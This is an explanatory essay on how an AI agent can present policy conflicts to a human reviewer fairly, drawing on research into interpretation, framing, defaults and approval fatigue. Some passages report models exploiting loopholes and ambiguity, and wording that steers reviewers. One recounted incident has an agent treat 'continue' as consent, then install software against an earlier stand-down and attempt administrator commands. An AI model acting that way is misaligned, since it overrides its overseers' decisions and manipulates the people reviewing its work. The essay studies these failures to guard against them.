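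The researchers divided the participants into three groups. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage. In the third group, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the uncertainty. Only three people in the study opened none of it.

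These rates are high compared with earlier studies that put the evidence behind links to other websites, where only 10% to 28% of people clicked. Warren and colleagues suggest that people read more because the evidence was in the same window as the task. The earlier studies used different tasks, so we can't be sure that placement made the difference. Having the full clause open inside the escalation message is still an easy precaution, with the link to the original document as a backup.

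The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, but they did no measurable harm. Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. These explanations quoted or summarised the evidence, which may have made mistakes easier to notice. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation based on cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive, and that readers may find the cherry-picking harder to detect in longer documents. An agent that explained the HR rule using only its first four words would be cherry-picking in this way. The agent should therefore quote the rule's full sentence and put any explanation below it.

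The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and participants complained about it. Some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style or its use of statistics. A reviewer who knows the company would have less need to guess, but would still want to know whether a sentence came from a formal policy or an old email.

### The quotations in the travel message

The text below would go in the space left for the two policies in the factual part of the travel message. The titles, section number, version numbers and exact dates are invented, and the words in square brackets stand for buttons.

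> HR Travel Policy, section 4.2, version 3 (owned by HR, in force since 15 January 2024)
>
> "Book a refundable fare when a trip may be cancelled."
>
> [Show all of section 4] [Open version 3]
>
> Finance Notice on Travel Costs, version 1 (owned by Finance, in force since 2 March 2026)
>
> "Book the lowest available fare."
>
> [Show the whole notice] [Open version 1]
>
> The agent read both documents in full. It found no exceptions to either sentence and no definitions of "may be cancelled" or "lowest available fare".

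The first button in each pair opens the surrounding text inside the message, and the second opens the original document. The software would fill in the document details and copy the quotations. The agent would write only the last two sentences, and the reviewer could check them against the full text.

The note about definitions matters because the exact words don't show whether HR meant nearly every trip or only those with a known risk.

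## How should the competing readings be stated?

For each reading, the agent should give the reviewer the policy wording that supports it, the argument from that wording to a conclusion, the fact that would prove the reading wrong, and the action the agent would take if the reviewer accepted it. The reviewer then knows what to check and can see whether the disagreement matters. If two readings lead to the same action, the reviewer doesn't need to choose between them yet.

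PolicyBank, a study by Choi and colleagues, describes a shop whose policy lets a customer exchange a product for "an item of the same product but of different product option", such as another colour. A customer receives a broken chair and wants an identical one that works. On a literal reading, "different product option" rules this out, so the agent refuses. This reading would be wrong if the shop had a separate rule for defective goods. On a second reading, the clause was written for customers who change their minds about a colour or size, without broken goods in mind, so the agent sends an identical chair. This reading would be wrong if the shop wanted all defective goods to go through returns. Choi and colleagues take the second reading to be what the shop meant, and they call following the literal text in such cases "compliant but wrong".

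### Seven kinds of argument

The literal reading of the chair clause relies on ordinary meaning, and the other reading relies on purpose. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) repeats a standard legal example of the same conflict, the question of whether a park's ban on vehicles covers an ambulance. It does if "vehicle" has its ordinary meaning, but whoever wrote the ban probably didn't want to keep ambulances away from injured visitors.

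An interpreter can also appeal to the context of the words or to the consequences of each reading. When two documents conflict, the interpreter can also rank them by date, by how specific they are, or by the authority behind them. The table applies all seven arguments to the travel case.

| Kind of argument | In the travel case | Ticket it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | A trip with a 40% risk "may be cancelled", and $410 is the "lowest available fare" | Neither, because each rule has a plain meaning |
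| Context | The agent found no definitions or exceptions in either document | Neither |
| Purpose | HR probably wanted to avoid paying for empty seats, and Finance to cut spending | Neither clearly |
| Consequences | The company could pay $280 for flexibility nobody uses, or lose $410 | Neither clearly |
| Later document | The HR policy dates from 2024 and the Finance notice from 2026 | Non-refundable |
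| More specific rule | The HR rule covers trips that may be cancelled, and the Finance rule covers all trips | Refundable |
| Higher authority | The agent found nothing that ranks one department above the other | Neither |

Only two of the arguments clearly favour a ticket, and they favour different ones. One is that the later document should prevail, because an organisation that issues a new instruction has presumably changed its mind. The other is that the more specific rule should prevail, because whoever wrote it was thinking of uncertain trips, while whoever wrote the general fare rule may never have considered them. An old legal maxim holds that a later general law does not repeal an earlier specific one. That would favour the HR rule, but the company has never adopted the maxim, and an agent that applied it without saying so would be making the reviewer's decision.

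If HR meant "may be cancelled" to include nearly every trip, its rule is hardly more specific than the Finance notice, and the argument from specificity is weaker. The agent should point this out, because the reviewer can settle what HR meant by asking them.

Naming the kind of argument matters because the choice of argument can decide the answer. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five openly available models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules, adapted from the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

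The researchers then told the models how to interpret the rules, using 12 strategies adapted from American law. One strategy was to read a rule narrowly, staying close to its text, and another was to read it broadly, in light of its purpose. These two could lead the same model to opposite verdicts on the same conversation. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, though this varied from rule to rule. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, specifying a strategy usually made the models more consistent with each other. A company could get the same benefit by choosing one strategy for all its agents. But if it hasn't chosen one, the reviewer needs to see which strategy produced each reading.

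### A reading that reconciles the texts

Before the agent reports a contradiction, it should look for a reading that lets staff obey both rules. In the travel case, staff could book the lowest available *refundable* fare when a trip may be cancelled. But this reading assumes that "available" means only fares HR allows, which the Finance notice doesn't say.

This reading leads to the same $690 ticket that HR's rule requires on its own, even though it sounds like a compromise. If the trip goes ahead, the company pays the full $280 extra, and Finance gets only the assurance that nobody bought an even more expensive refundable fare. The agent should present this reading as another argument for the refundable ticket, because calling it "a way to satisfy both departments" would make it seem that nobody could object to that ticket.

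### Would each owner accept the statement?

A simple test of fairness is whether the owner of each document would accept the agent's statement of that document's side. The owner doesn't have to agree that the other side is reasonable, only that the message makes their own case as they would make it. Consider this sentence:

> HR's old policy prefers expensive flexible tickets, but Finance's current notice requires staff to save money.

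HR would reject this wording. Its policy is still in force, so "old" and "current" are misleading, and "prefers" makes a requirement sound optional. HR would also want the reader to know that the rule is for trips that may be cancelled. A message could just as easily be unfair to Finance, which would object if the message described its notice as a general cost-saving memo and the HR policy as a specific safeguard.

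If the conflict is within a single document, that document has only one owner, so the test should involve the people who would argue for each reading. For example, if the conflict is over whether a customer can return shoes worn once around the living room, those people are the customer and the manager of the returns desk.

The policy owners usually can't read the message before the deadline, so the agent would have to guess their reactions. A company can do better by showing HR and Finance a sample of past messages and asking each department to mark any sentence about its own policy that it would change. The developer can then correct the agent's instructions. The test doesn't require the two sides to be equally long or seem equally strong, because requiring that could create false balance when one case is weaker.

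The readings in the travel message could go below the quotations, in the same order:

> The case for the refundable ticket ($690) is that HR requires a refundable fare for a trip that "may be cancelled", and the traveller gives this trip a 40% chance of cancellation. The HR rule specifically covers uncertain trips, while the Finance rule covers fares in general. Staff can also follow both rules if "lowest available fare" means the lowest fare of the type HR requires. This case fails if Finance meant its notice to end refundable bookings, and it is weaker if HR applies its rule to every trip. The case for the non-refundable ticket ($410) is that Finance requires the "lowest available fare" and makes no exception for trips that may be cancelled. Its notice is two years newer than the HR policy, so the company may have changed its approach. This case fails if Finance meant staff to compare only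 the fares that HR allows.

Both cases depend mainly on what Finance meant, so a reviewer who has time for one phone call knows whom to ring.

### How often do real policies divide their readers?

The travel documents are invented, and real policies may seldom leave so much room for interpretation. Borkakoty and colleagues used a real one, Amazon's return policy, in DRIP-R. They wrote 40 return requests that depend on an unclear clause and gave each to ten simulated customers with different personalities, for 400 scenarios. Four models then acted as the customer service agent. A case could end in one of seven ways, including a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a refusal or a transfer to a human.

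All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios. In 13.3%, they reached four different outcomes. Some of this disagreement was random variation. When each model was run three times on a subset of the scenarios, two runs of GPT-4.1 agreed 69.5% of the time, compared with only 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b. The conversations also differed from run to run, so the models weren't always given the same facts. But people found the requests hard too. Two annotators, who saw the policy and ten of the requests but none of the models' answers, disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible.

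Cao looked for the causes in the policy text by auditing the airline and retail policies from the widely used test of customer-service agents. Cao asked whether each clause covers the situation, settles the borderline cases, combines clearly with the other clauses, and relies on anything unstated. An agent could ask the same four questions to look for readings it has missed.

Cao found 17 places where the policy text supports more than one action and examined 1,968 runs by three models. The unclear clauses affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Models succeeded in 37% of the runs on those seven and in 51% on the rest. Most of that gap came from GPT-5, which succeeded in 32.1% of its runs on the affected tasks and 64.5% on the others. The other two models did about five points worse on the affected tasks, a difference of only one or two of the 28 runs each made on them. In the retail half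 of the test, the unclear clauses made no difference because the order software blocked the disputed actions however the agent read the policy.

The people who maintain the test later revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged. Two of the tasks depend on whether a passenger with the cheapest type of ticket may upgrade it and then change the flight. The maintainers allowed this in one task and refused it in the other. A company's reviewers could contradict each other in the same way if they answer one case at a time and never see that an earlier case involved the same clause.

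### Vague wording and real disagreement

A policy can be hard to apply because no reader can tell what it requires or because readers are sure of different things. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, separate the two. Each reader considers a concrete case and answers two questions: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? The reader's score, *x*, is 1 for a clear "permitted", 0 for a clear "prohibited", and 0.5 if the reader answers no to both questions or yes to both. If *x̄* is the average score, the disagreement over that case is

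*d* = 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*)

This is 0 when every reader is certain of the same answer, and 1 when the average is exactly in the middle. It is also the sum of two parts:

*d* = average of 4*x*(1 − *x*) + 4 × variance of *x*

The first part measures how uncertain individual readers are, and the second measures how much they differ from each other. Suppose four people consider whether the HR policy permits a non-refundable ticket for a trip with a 2% risk of cancellation. If all four score 0.5, *d* is 1 and all of it comes from the first part. If two are sure the policy permits the ticket and two are sure the policy prohibits it, *d* is again 1, but all of it comes from the second part.

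With the first result, the agent has no competing readings to report, so it should tell the reviewer which definition is missing. With the second, it should state both readings.

The researchers compared the measure with human judgements on 20 policies about speech at universities. For each policy, they asked 30 American adults, balanced by political party, to apply it to 20 cases based on real disputes. When a language model played the readers, its ranking of the policies from least to most ambiguous correlated moderately with the human ranking on this one subject (0.48, where 1 would mean the same order).

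Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was gave a weaker match. On another set of policies, written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings nearly reversed the intended order. That test was deliberately hard, but it suggests that an agent should test a policy on several concrete cases before calling the text clear. For the HR rule, it could try trips with a 2%, 40% and 90% risk of cancellation.

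### How many readings?

The message should have one paragraph for each action that a defensible reading supports. The travel case has three readings but needs only two paragraphs, because two of the readings support the refundable ticket and one opposes it. If the agent numbered the three readings separately, the reviewer might count them as votes, even though the number on each side mostly reflects how long the agent looked for readings.

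A return request might need three paragraphs, one each for the readings that lead to a refund, a replacement and a refusal. Two readings that lead to the same action need separate paragraphs only if the software will reuse the reviewer's answer and the readings would produce different rules for later cases.

### When the agent has another goal

An agent that writes the readings may have instructions that favour one of them, such as a target for cutting travel costs. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested what models do in that position. In one experiment, they told a model to keep as many of its objects, such as gold rings or pencils, as it could, and to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of them. People who ask for some rings nearly always want more than one, and the larger models always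 recognised this when asked what the user wanted. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct still gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials. In its written reasoning, it described "some" as ambiguous and chose the smallest amount that would count as compliance.

A second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", which people can group in two ways. The models had to apply such a rule to a tax bill or to their own score in a card game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet most often chose the more favourable grouping, though far from every time. The tax results are harder to interpret because many models identified the lower bill as the one the government would prefer. In the first experiment, several models, including some trained to reason at length, showed little or none of this behaviour.

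These models are now old, and the researchers had put the conflict of goals into the prompt. Evidence on newer models shows a milder form of the behaviour. Borkakoty and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in an airline policy to complete a booking task in a way the test's designers had not intended. In Cao's audit, GPT-5 tried workarounds most often, while Kimi-K2-Thinking tended to refuse them. In those cases the models were trying to help a customer, and nobody had given them a rival goal.

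A much weaker instruction can also shift an agent's reading. Borkakoty and colleagues gave agents different personas but the same policy and requests. They found that, with all four models, agents with a "direct" persona refused the most returns and "very helpful" ones the fewest.

None of these studies examined escalation messages, in which an agent might describe one reading more favourably than the other. As a precaution, a developer could have the readings written by a separate run of the model that isn't given the savings target or the persona. The message should also disclose any such target, because a reviewer who knows that the agent was told to cut costs will look harder at its case for the cheaper ticket.

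### Does the reading survive rewording?

Even when a model has no other goal, its interpretation can depend on how someone phrases the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance claims and asked whether the policy covered each one. They worded the question nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no" or by asking whether the model agreed that the customer was *not* covered. Of the 2,070 pairs of model and claim, only nine produced the same verdict under all nine wordings.

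Today's models are probably better than that result suggests. Most of the 15 models tested were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and some of the wordings contained double negatives that also confuse people. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 claims. But the researchers point out that anyone with an interest in the outcome could keep rewording the question until the model gave the answer they wanted.

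More recent work suggests that the problem is concentrated in borderline cases, and a policy conflict is borderline almost by definition. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) measured how often models contradicted their own labels when researchers put neutral phrases around the same item. A Claude Opus model did so on 33% of borderline items and 5% of clear ones, and GPT-4o on 44% and 7%. Some other models in the test, including a Claude Sonnet model, were at least as stable on borderline items as on clear ones.

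Rewording the policy can have the same effect as rewording the question. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which a DeepSeek model judged an agent's action safe under a written policy all three times it was asked. The verdict changed to unsafe when the researchers replaced some words with synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not", and also when they moved an exception to the front. This one case was chosen to illustrate a failure, but it shows why a developer can't detect the problem by repeating the same question.

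The developer should have the software ask, in several neutral wordings, which action the policies require. If the answer changes, the agent has no basis for presenting either reading as settled. But a stable answer proves less than it seems to. Three of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested each gave the same verdict on all 138 claims when given the plainest wording, apparently regardless of what the claims were about.

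### How to report a weak reading

The agent should explain a reading's weakness by pointing to the words or facts that count against it. A percentage would be less useful, because a model can be confident about a reading that few people share. In one of the insurance claims, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden "flow of water". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of the people who answered the same question thought the policy covered her. Pointing out that the policy says "water" and the tub held paint would tell a reviewer more than an estimate that the claim is 90% likely to be covered.

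If a known fact defeats a reading, the agent can leave it out, unless the reviewer is likely to think of it anyway. In that case one sentence can give the reading and the fact that rules it out. A reading that is possible but strained should also get a sentence, so that it doesn't look as strong as the main ones. The travel case has one of these, which the agent could add below the two main cases:

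> "Lowest available fare" could also mean the lowest expected cost after cancellations. The notice mentions only the fare, and the answer on this reading would depend on the 40% figure, which the agent could not confirm.

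## How can wording steer a busy reviewer?

An agent can state every fact correctly and still push the reviewer towards one ticket through its wording, order, emphasis or choice of options. Here are two possible first lines for the travel message, both true:

> Decision needed by 16:55. The refundable ticket is $280 above the lowest fare.

> Decision needed by 16:55. The non-refundable ticket means $410 lost if the trip is cancelled.

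Suppose the rest of the message is the same in both versions and gives both prices, the 40% risk and the airline's refund terms. The first line leads a reviewer to see the refundable ticket as an overspend to justify rather than, as with the second, a way to prevent a loss. Either reviewer could work out the other figure in a few seconds if they thought to. If more reviewers buy the refundable ticket after reading the second line than after the first, the wording has steered some of them, because the facts were the same.

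### Gains and losses

In the best-known experiment on wording, published in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die, and under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

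The travel case has nearly the same structure. Suppose the company has set aside $690 for the ticket and the airline gives no credit for a cancelled non-refundable fare. The agent could then describe the choice in two ways:

| Description | Non-refundable ticket | Refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Money kept | $280 for certain | 40% chance of $690, otherwise nothing |
| Money spent | $410 for certain | 60% chance of $690, otherwise nothing |

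Both rows describe the same outcomes. If reviewers behaved like the people in the experiment, more of them would choose the non-refundable ticket after reading the first row and the refundable one after reading the second. That prediction could easily be wrong, because most people think of a refundable ticket as the cautious choice, and an air fare matters much less than 600 lives. But the agent still has to describe the money, and neither row is obviously neutral.

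### What the reviewer reads first

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reading order on 278 people in the United States who judged four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Each participant read the product description, then an AI summary of the customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. After each step, they rated the product and said how likely they were to buy it for a friend. Both the summaries and the reviews came in positive and negative versions.

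People tended to form their judgement from whatever they read first. The AI summary had more influence when it came before the reviews, but the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to report whether an agent's wording affects them.

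An escalation message normally puts the agent's account first and the full documents behind a button, the order in which the AI summaries had the most influence. Reading the reviews could still change an opinion formed from a summary, so a reviewer who goes on to read the policy may likewise be able to correct a slanted account.

A larger experiment suggests that position matters less for decisions than for opinions. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries moved people's attitudes towards their own slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Attitudes moved more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle, but its position made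 no significant difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Choosing a ticket is closer to an intention than to an attitude, so the order of the two cases in an escalation message may have only a slight effect.

The agent still has to present one side's case first. The travel message puts HR first because its policy is older, and a fixed rule like this keeps the agent from choosing the order to suit an argument. But it also gives HR the advantage of going first every time this conflict comes up. If the software chose the order at random, the advantage would even out over many reviews, though each reviewer would still see only one order.

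The first number in a message can also act as an anchor, pulling later judgements towards it. In another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the answer.

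An agent's figures are usually more relevant than that, which makes their influence harder to notice. Opening the message with the $410 fare makes the $690 fare look expensive. Opening with the traveller's last trip, which cost $1,150, makes both fares look cheap and the extra $280 seem trivial. The agent should leave out the old price unless a policy refers to it.

### Options, defaults and labels

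How an agent presents the options can make one answer look normal. "Approve an extra $280 for a refundable ticket?" makes the cheaper ticket look like the standard purchase and the refundable one like a favour to the traveller. "Approve the use of a non-refundable ticket for an uncertain trip?" makes the refundable ticket look standard. If the agent also lists a $980 business-class ticket that nobody wants, the $690 fare looks like the moderate choice.

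Defaults can strongly affect what people choose, even when changing them takes almost no effort. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors, and when they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed.

Suppose the travel software bought the lowest fare at 16:55 if nobody replied. If the reviewer was stuck in a meeting, the conflict would be settled in Finance's favour before they had opened the message. A reviewer who did open it might assume the default is the company's preferred answer. The organisation can't avoid having a default, but it can state in the message that the default isn't a recommendation.

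Labels can steer the reviewer by assuming an answer to the policy question. If the agent calls the $410 fare the "compliant option", it assumes that the Finance notice overrides the HR policy, which is what the reviewer has to decide. Calling the refundable fare an "exception", "override" or "upgrade" has the same problem. Unlike an argument, a label gives the reviewer a conclusion with no reasoning to check. The agent should call the tickets "refundable" and "non-refundable", as the airline does.

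### Detail, omission and urgency

An agent can also favour one ticket by giving more reasons for it. If it writes four accurate sentences for the refundable fare and one for the other, the case for the refundable fare will probably look stronger, even if the single sentence is the better argument.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint covering 18,978 text conversations, provides some indirect evidence for this. In most of the conversations, an AI system or a person tried to change someone's mind about a British policy question. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people moved. The number of *accurate* claims was a weaker predictor, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims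 were wrong.

The preprint doesn't show that one short message can do the same. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply. When the researchers limited the AI systems to about 50 words per reply, at human writing speed, the systems only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The people they persuaded were survey participants with no responsibility for the policies, whereas a reviewer knows the company and has to answer for the decision.

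Short messages can still sway people. Even at that length, over about six exchanges, the AI systems moved people nearly 10 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. The effect of the unrestricted systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, but that wouldn't help a reviewer who has to choose a ticket the same afternoon.

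Omission is the extreme form of unequal detail. If the agent leaves out the 40% risk, the reviewer has little reason to consider a refundable fare. Omission changes which facts the reviewer has, so it isn't steering in the strict sense. It is also harder to correct than a slanted sentence, which the reviewer can rephrase.

The agent can state a deadline calmly or use it to pressure the reviewer. "The fare hold ends at 17:00" lets the reviewer know how long they have to think. "URGENT: approve now to avoid losing this fare" leaves out the time and the other available replies, and it suggests that the fare is worth keeping.

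### Why lack of time makes this worse

Correcting for a slanted message takes some work. A reviewer who reads "$280 above the lowest fare" has to notice that the cheaper ticket has a cost too, find the refund terms, and compare the two amounts. A reviewer with half an hour may do this easily, but one with three minutes before a meeting is more likely to react to the figure in the first line.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on decades of research on automation to make a similar argument. People tend to prefer quick rules of thumb to slow reasoning, especially when mentally overloaded, and they don't easily switch to slow reasoning halfway through a task. They also tend to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. This is a position paper with no new experiment. Overload isn't quite the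 same as a deadline, but both leave the reviewer with less attention for anything in the message that the first line doesn't mention.

Reviewers who have to click "approve" many times can also stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files.

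Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and researchers replaced one prompt partway through with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

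Anthropic published these results in support of a product that replaces most of the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own files. Real users may be more careful, but they may also see far more prompts.

The company also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. People evidently push back when a request is less routine and gives them something to judge. A policy conflict is more like a plan than a permission prompt, but reviewers may miss the difference if the message arrives in the same queue as 50 routine approvals and looks just like them.

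Even an attentive reviewer can't judge a request that gives too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, for example by deleting or leaking them. Most were issues posted on the software site GitHub, and some came from security researchers rather than affected users. The way users reviewed requests contributed to 105 of the reports. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31, with some reports counted under both. One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so even a careful reviewer couldn't have judged the request from its text.

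Zhong and colleagues looked only at cases where something had gone wrong or could have, so we can't use their numbers to estimate how often a poor prompt leads to harm. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues is better evidence that short prompts hide problems.

### Steering that nobody intended

A developer could tell an agent to make the cheaper ticket look better. An agent can also slant a message just by summarising, because a summary has to leave some things out and reword the rest.

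Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured how often LLM summaries change the tone of a text. They had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews, and used another model to classify each text and summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, 21.86% of summaries had a different tone from the original. For every model, on both kinds of text, more than half of these changes were towards neutral. A neutral summary of a warning leaves out part of what the warning's author wanted readers to know.

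In about 6% of cases, the summary also followed the beginning of the text noticeably more closely than the middle. An agent that does the same could miss an exception in the middle of a policy.

The models in that study were small or are now old, including GPT-3.5-turbo. Alessa and colleagues also assumed, based on Tversky and Kahneman's work, that a change of framing would affect people's decisions, and didn't test this on readers.

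*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) checked whether each of 15,499 news summaries by 27 systems presented the story through a particular interpretation. In one example, the human-written summary reported a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A system's summary of the same article said the country had been "hit by a growing scandal". Both summaries are compatible with the facts, but the system's wording also steers how readers feel about them.

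Several of the larger systems, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, framed stories more often than the human writers did. Systems with extra training on this type of summary framed stories less often than the same systems without it, which suggests developers can reduce the problem. Three language models made most of the judgements, and experts who checked a sample agreed with 77.8% of their "framed" labels. The systems studied all date from 2024 or earlier, so neither set of measurements gives a rate for today's models.

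Training can also create a slant that no developer asked for. If a company trains its agent to produce messages that reviewers approve, the agent gets rewarded for confident, easily skimmed summaries, because tired reviewers approve those quickly. The next reviewers then have even less reason to stop and think. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a risk but don't report a measured case. They suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue.

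The reviewer reads the same line and may buy the same ticket whatever the cause. The cause matters to the developer, who can delete a bad instruction but has to change the training or test the output if there was no instruction.

### When "continue" became consent

Slanted wording can also affect how the agent understands the reply. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a university laboratory where an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled daily operations. The agent recommended the "immediate installation" of a software tool. A second agent objected that nobody had examined the security risks, and the head of the laboratory agreed to wait. The second agent told the first to stand down, and the first acknowledged this.

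Six hours after the first agent made its recommendation, the head of the laboratory sent it a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked, "Any insights from today?" The agent correctly described a problem with the laboratory's software, then presented the tool as the solution. The head of the laboratory replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started installing in the same turn. It installed 107 components, overwrote the list of its own skills, and tried to run a command as the system administrator. About twelve minutes after the exchange began, the head of the laboratory noticed and told it to stop.

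The head of the laboratory never decided to install anything, but the agent's framing changed what a vague reply could mean. "Continue" is a request for more observations when it follows a list of them, but it can be mistaken for approval when it follows a sales pitch. A travel message that ended by praising the $410 fare would create the same risk if the reviewer replied "OK, thanks".

The agent should therefore buy a ticket only if the reply names one. Cuadros and Maiga also recommend enforcing earlier refusals in software, because an agent can disregard a refusal that exists only as a message. Their evidence is a single incident in a system with very few restrictions, and Cuadros both built the system and took part in the conversation. They don't claim the social media thread caused the installation, since the agent's goal from the start was to get the tool.

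### How to measure steering

A company can test for steering with a randomised experiment. It writes two versions of a message with identical facts, has software choose at random which version each reviewer sees, and compares the decisions. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the wording. Before the test, someone outside the project should list the facts in each version and confirm that the lists match, because a missing fact could also affect the decisions.

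The number of cases depends on how small a shift the company wants to detect. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of reviewers who choose the refundable ticket after each version, and *p̄* the average of the two. The number of cases needed for each version is about

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm in either direction to 5% when the wording has no effect. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of the chosen size. For a shift from 50% to 60%, *p̄* is 0.55 and the formula gives 388 cases per version, or 776 in total. Detecting a shift from 50% to 70% would take about 93 cases per version, while detecting one from 50% to 55% would take about 1,565.

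Few companies have 776 live policy conflicts of the same kind, and using real ones would mean sending some reviewers a message the company suspects is slanted. It's easier to use old or invented cases. If 97 employees each decided eight cases, the company would have 776 decisions, and nobody would have to see both versions of the same case. Similarly, each participant in the experiment by Wang and colleagues judged four products.

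The software should choose the version separately for each case. If each employee saw only one version, a few people who always buy refundable tickets could make the wording appear to have an effect. That design would also need more cases. With eight cases per employee and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's decisions, the company would need 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many, or about 660 per version.

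The same set-up could test whether time pressure makes steering worse, by giving half of the employees three minutes per case and the rest unlimited time. This would need far more people, because the company would be comparing two differences instead of two shares. Detecting a 10-point gap between the hurried group's difference and the unhurried group's would take about four times as many cases in total.

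If the two versions get different results, wording matters, but the company can't tell which version is fairer, because this conflict has no correct answer to compare them with. A third version could help by giving both figures in its first line, "$280 more for the refundable ticket, or $410 lost if the trip is cancelled and the ticket is non-refundable". If its results were close to those of one original version, the other would probably be the one swaying reviewers. Even if all three had similar results, the company couldn't rule out a small effect, because with 388 cases per version and about half of the reviewers choosing each ticket, the margin of error on any difference is about seven percentage points either way.

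## Does seeing the agent's answer make the reviewer more accurate?

Seeing the agent's answer makes a reviewer more accurate when the answer is right and less accurate when it is wrong. The overall effect depends on how often the agent is right about the cases it escalates, and on whether it makes mistakes in the same cases as people. Nobody can measure accuracy when a policy conflict has no correct answer, so the evidence comes from tasks with known answers, such as spotting an animal in a photograph. In the experiment that most resembles an escalation, people did best when they knew that an AI system had left the decision to them but did not see its answer.

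### The photographs an AI system passed on

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used photographs from automatically triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten show no animal, because wind or heat can trigger the camera. An image-recognition model scored each photograph from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to show an animal. If the score fell in a range where the model was less reliable than people, the system deferred, leaving the photograph to a person.

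The researchers set the range so that the system deferred about 1% of photographs. The model was correct on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

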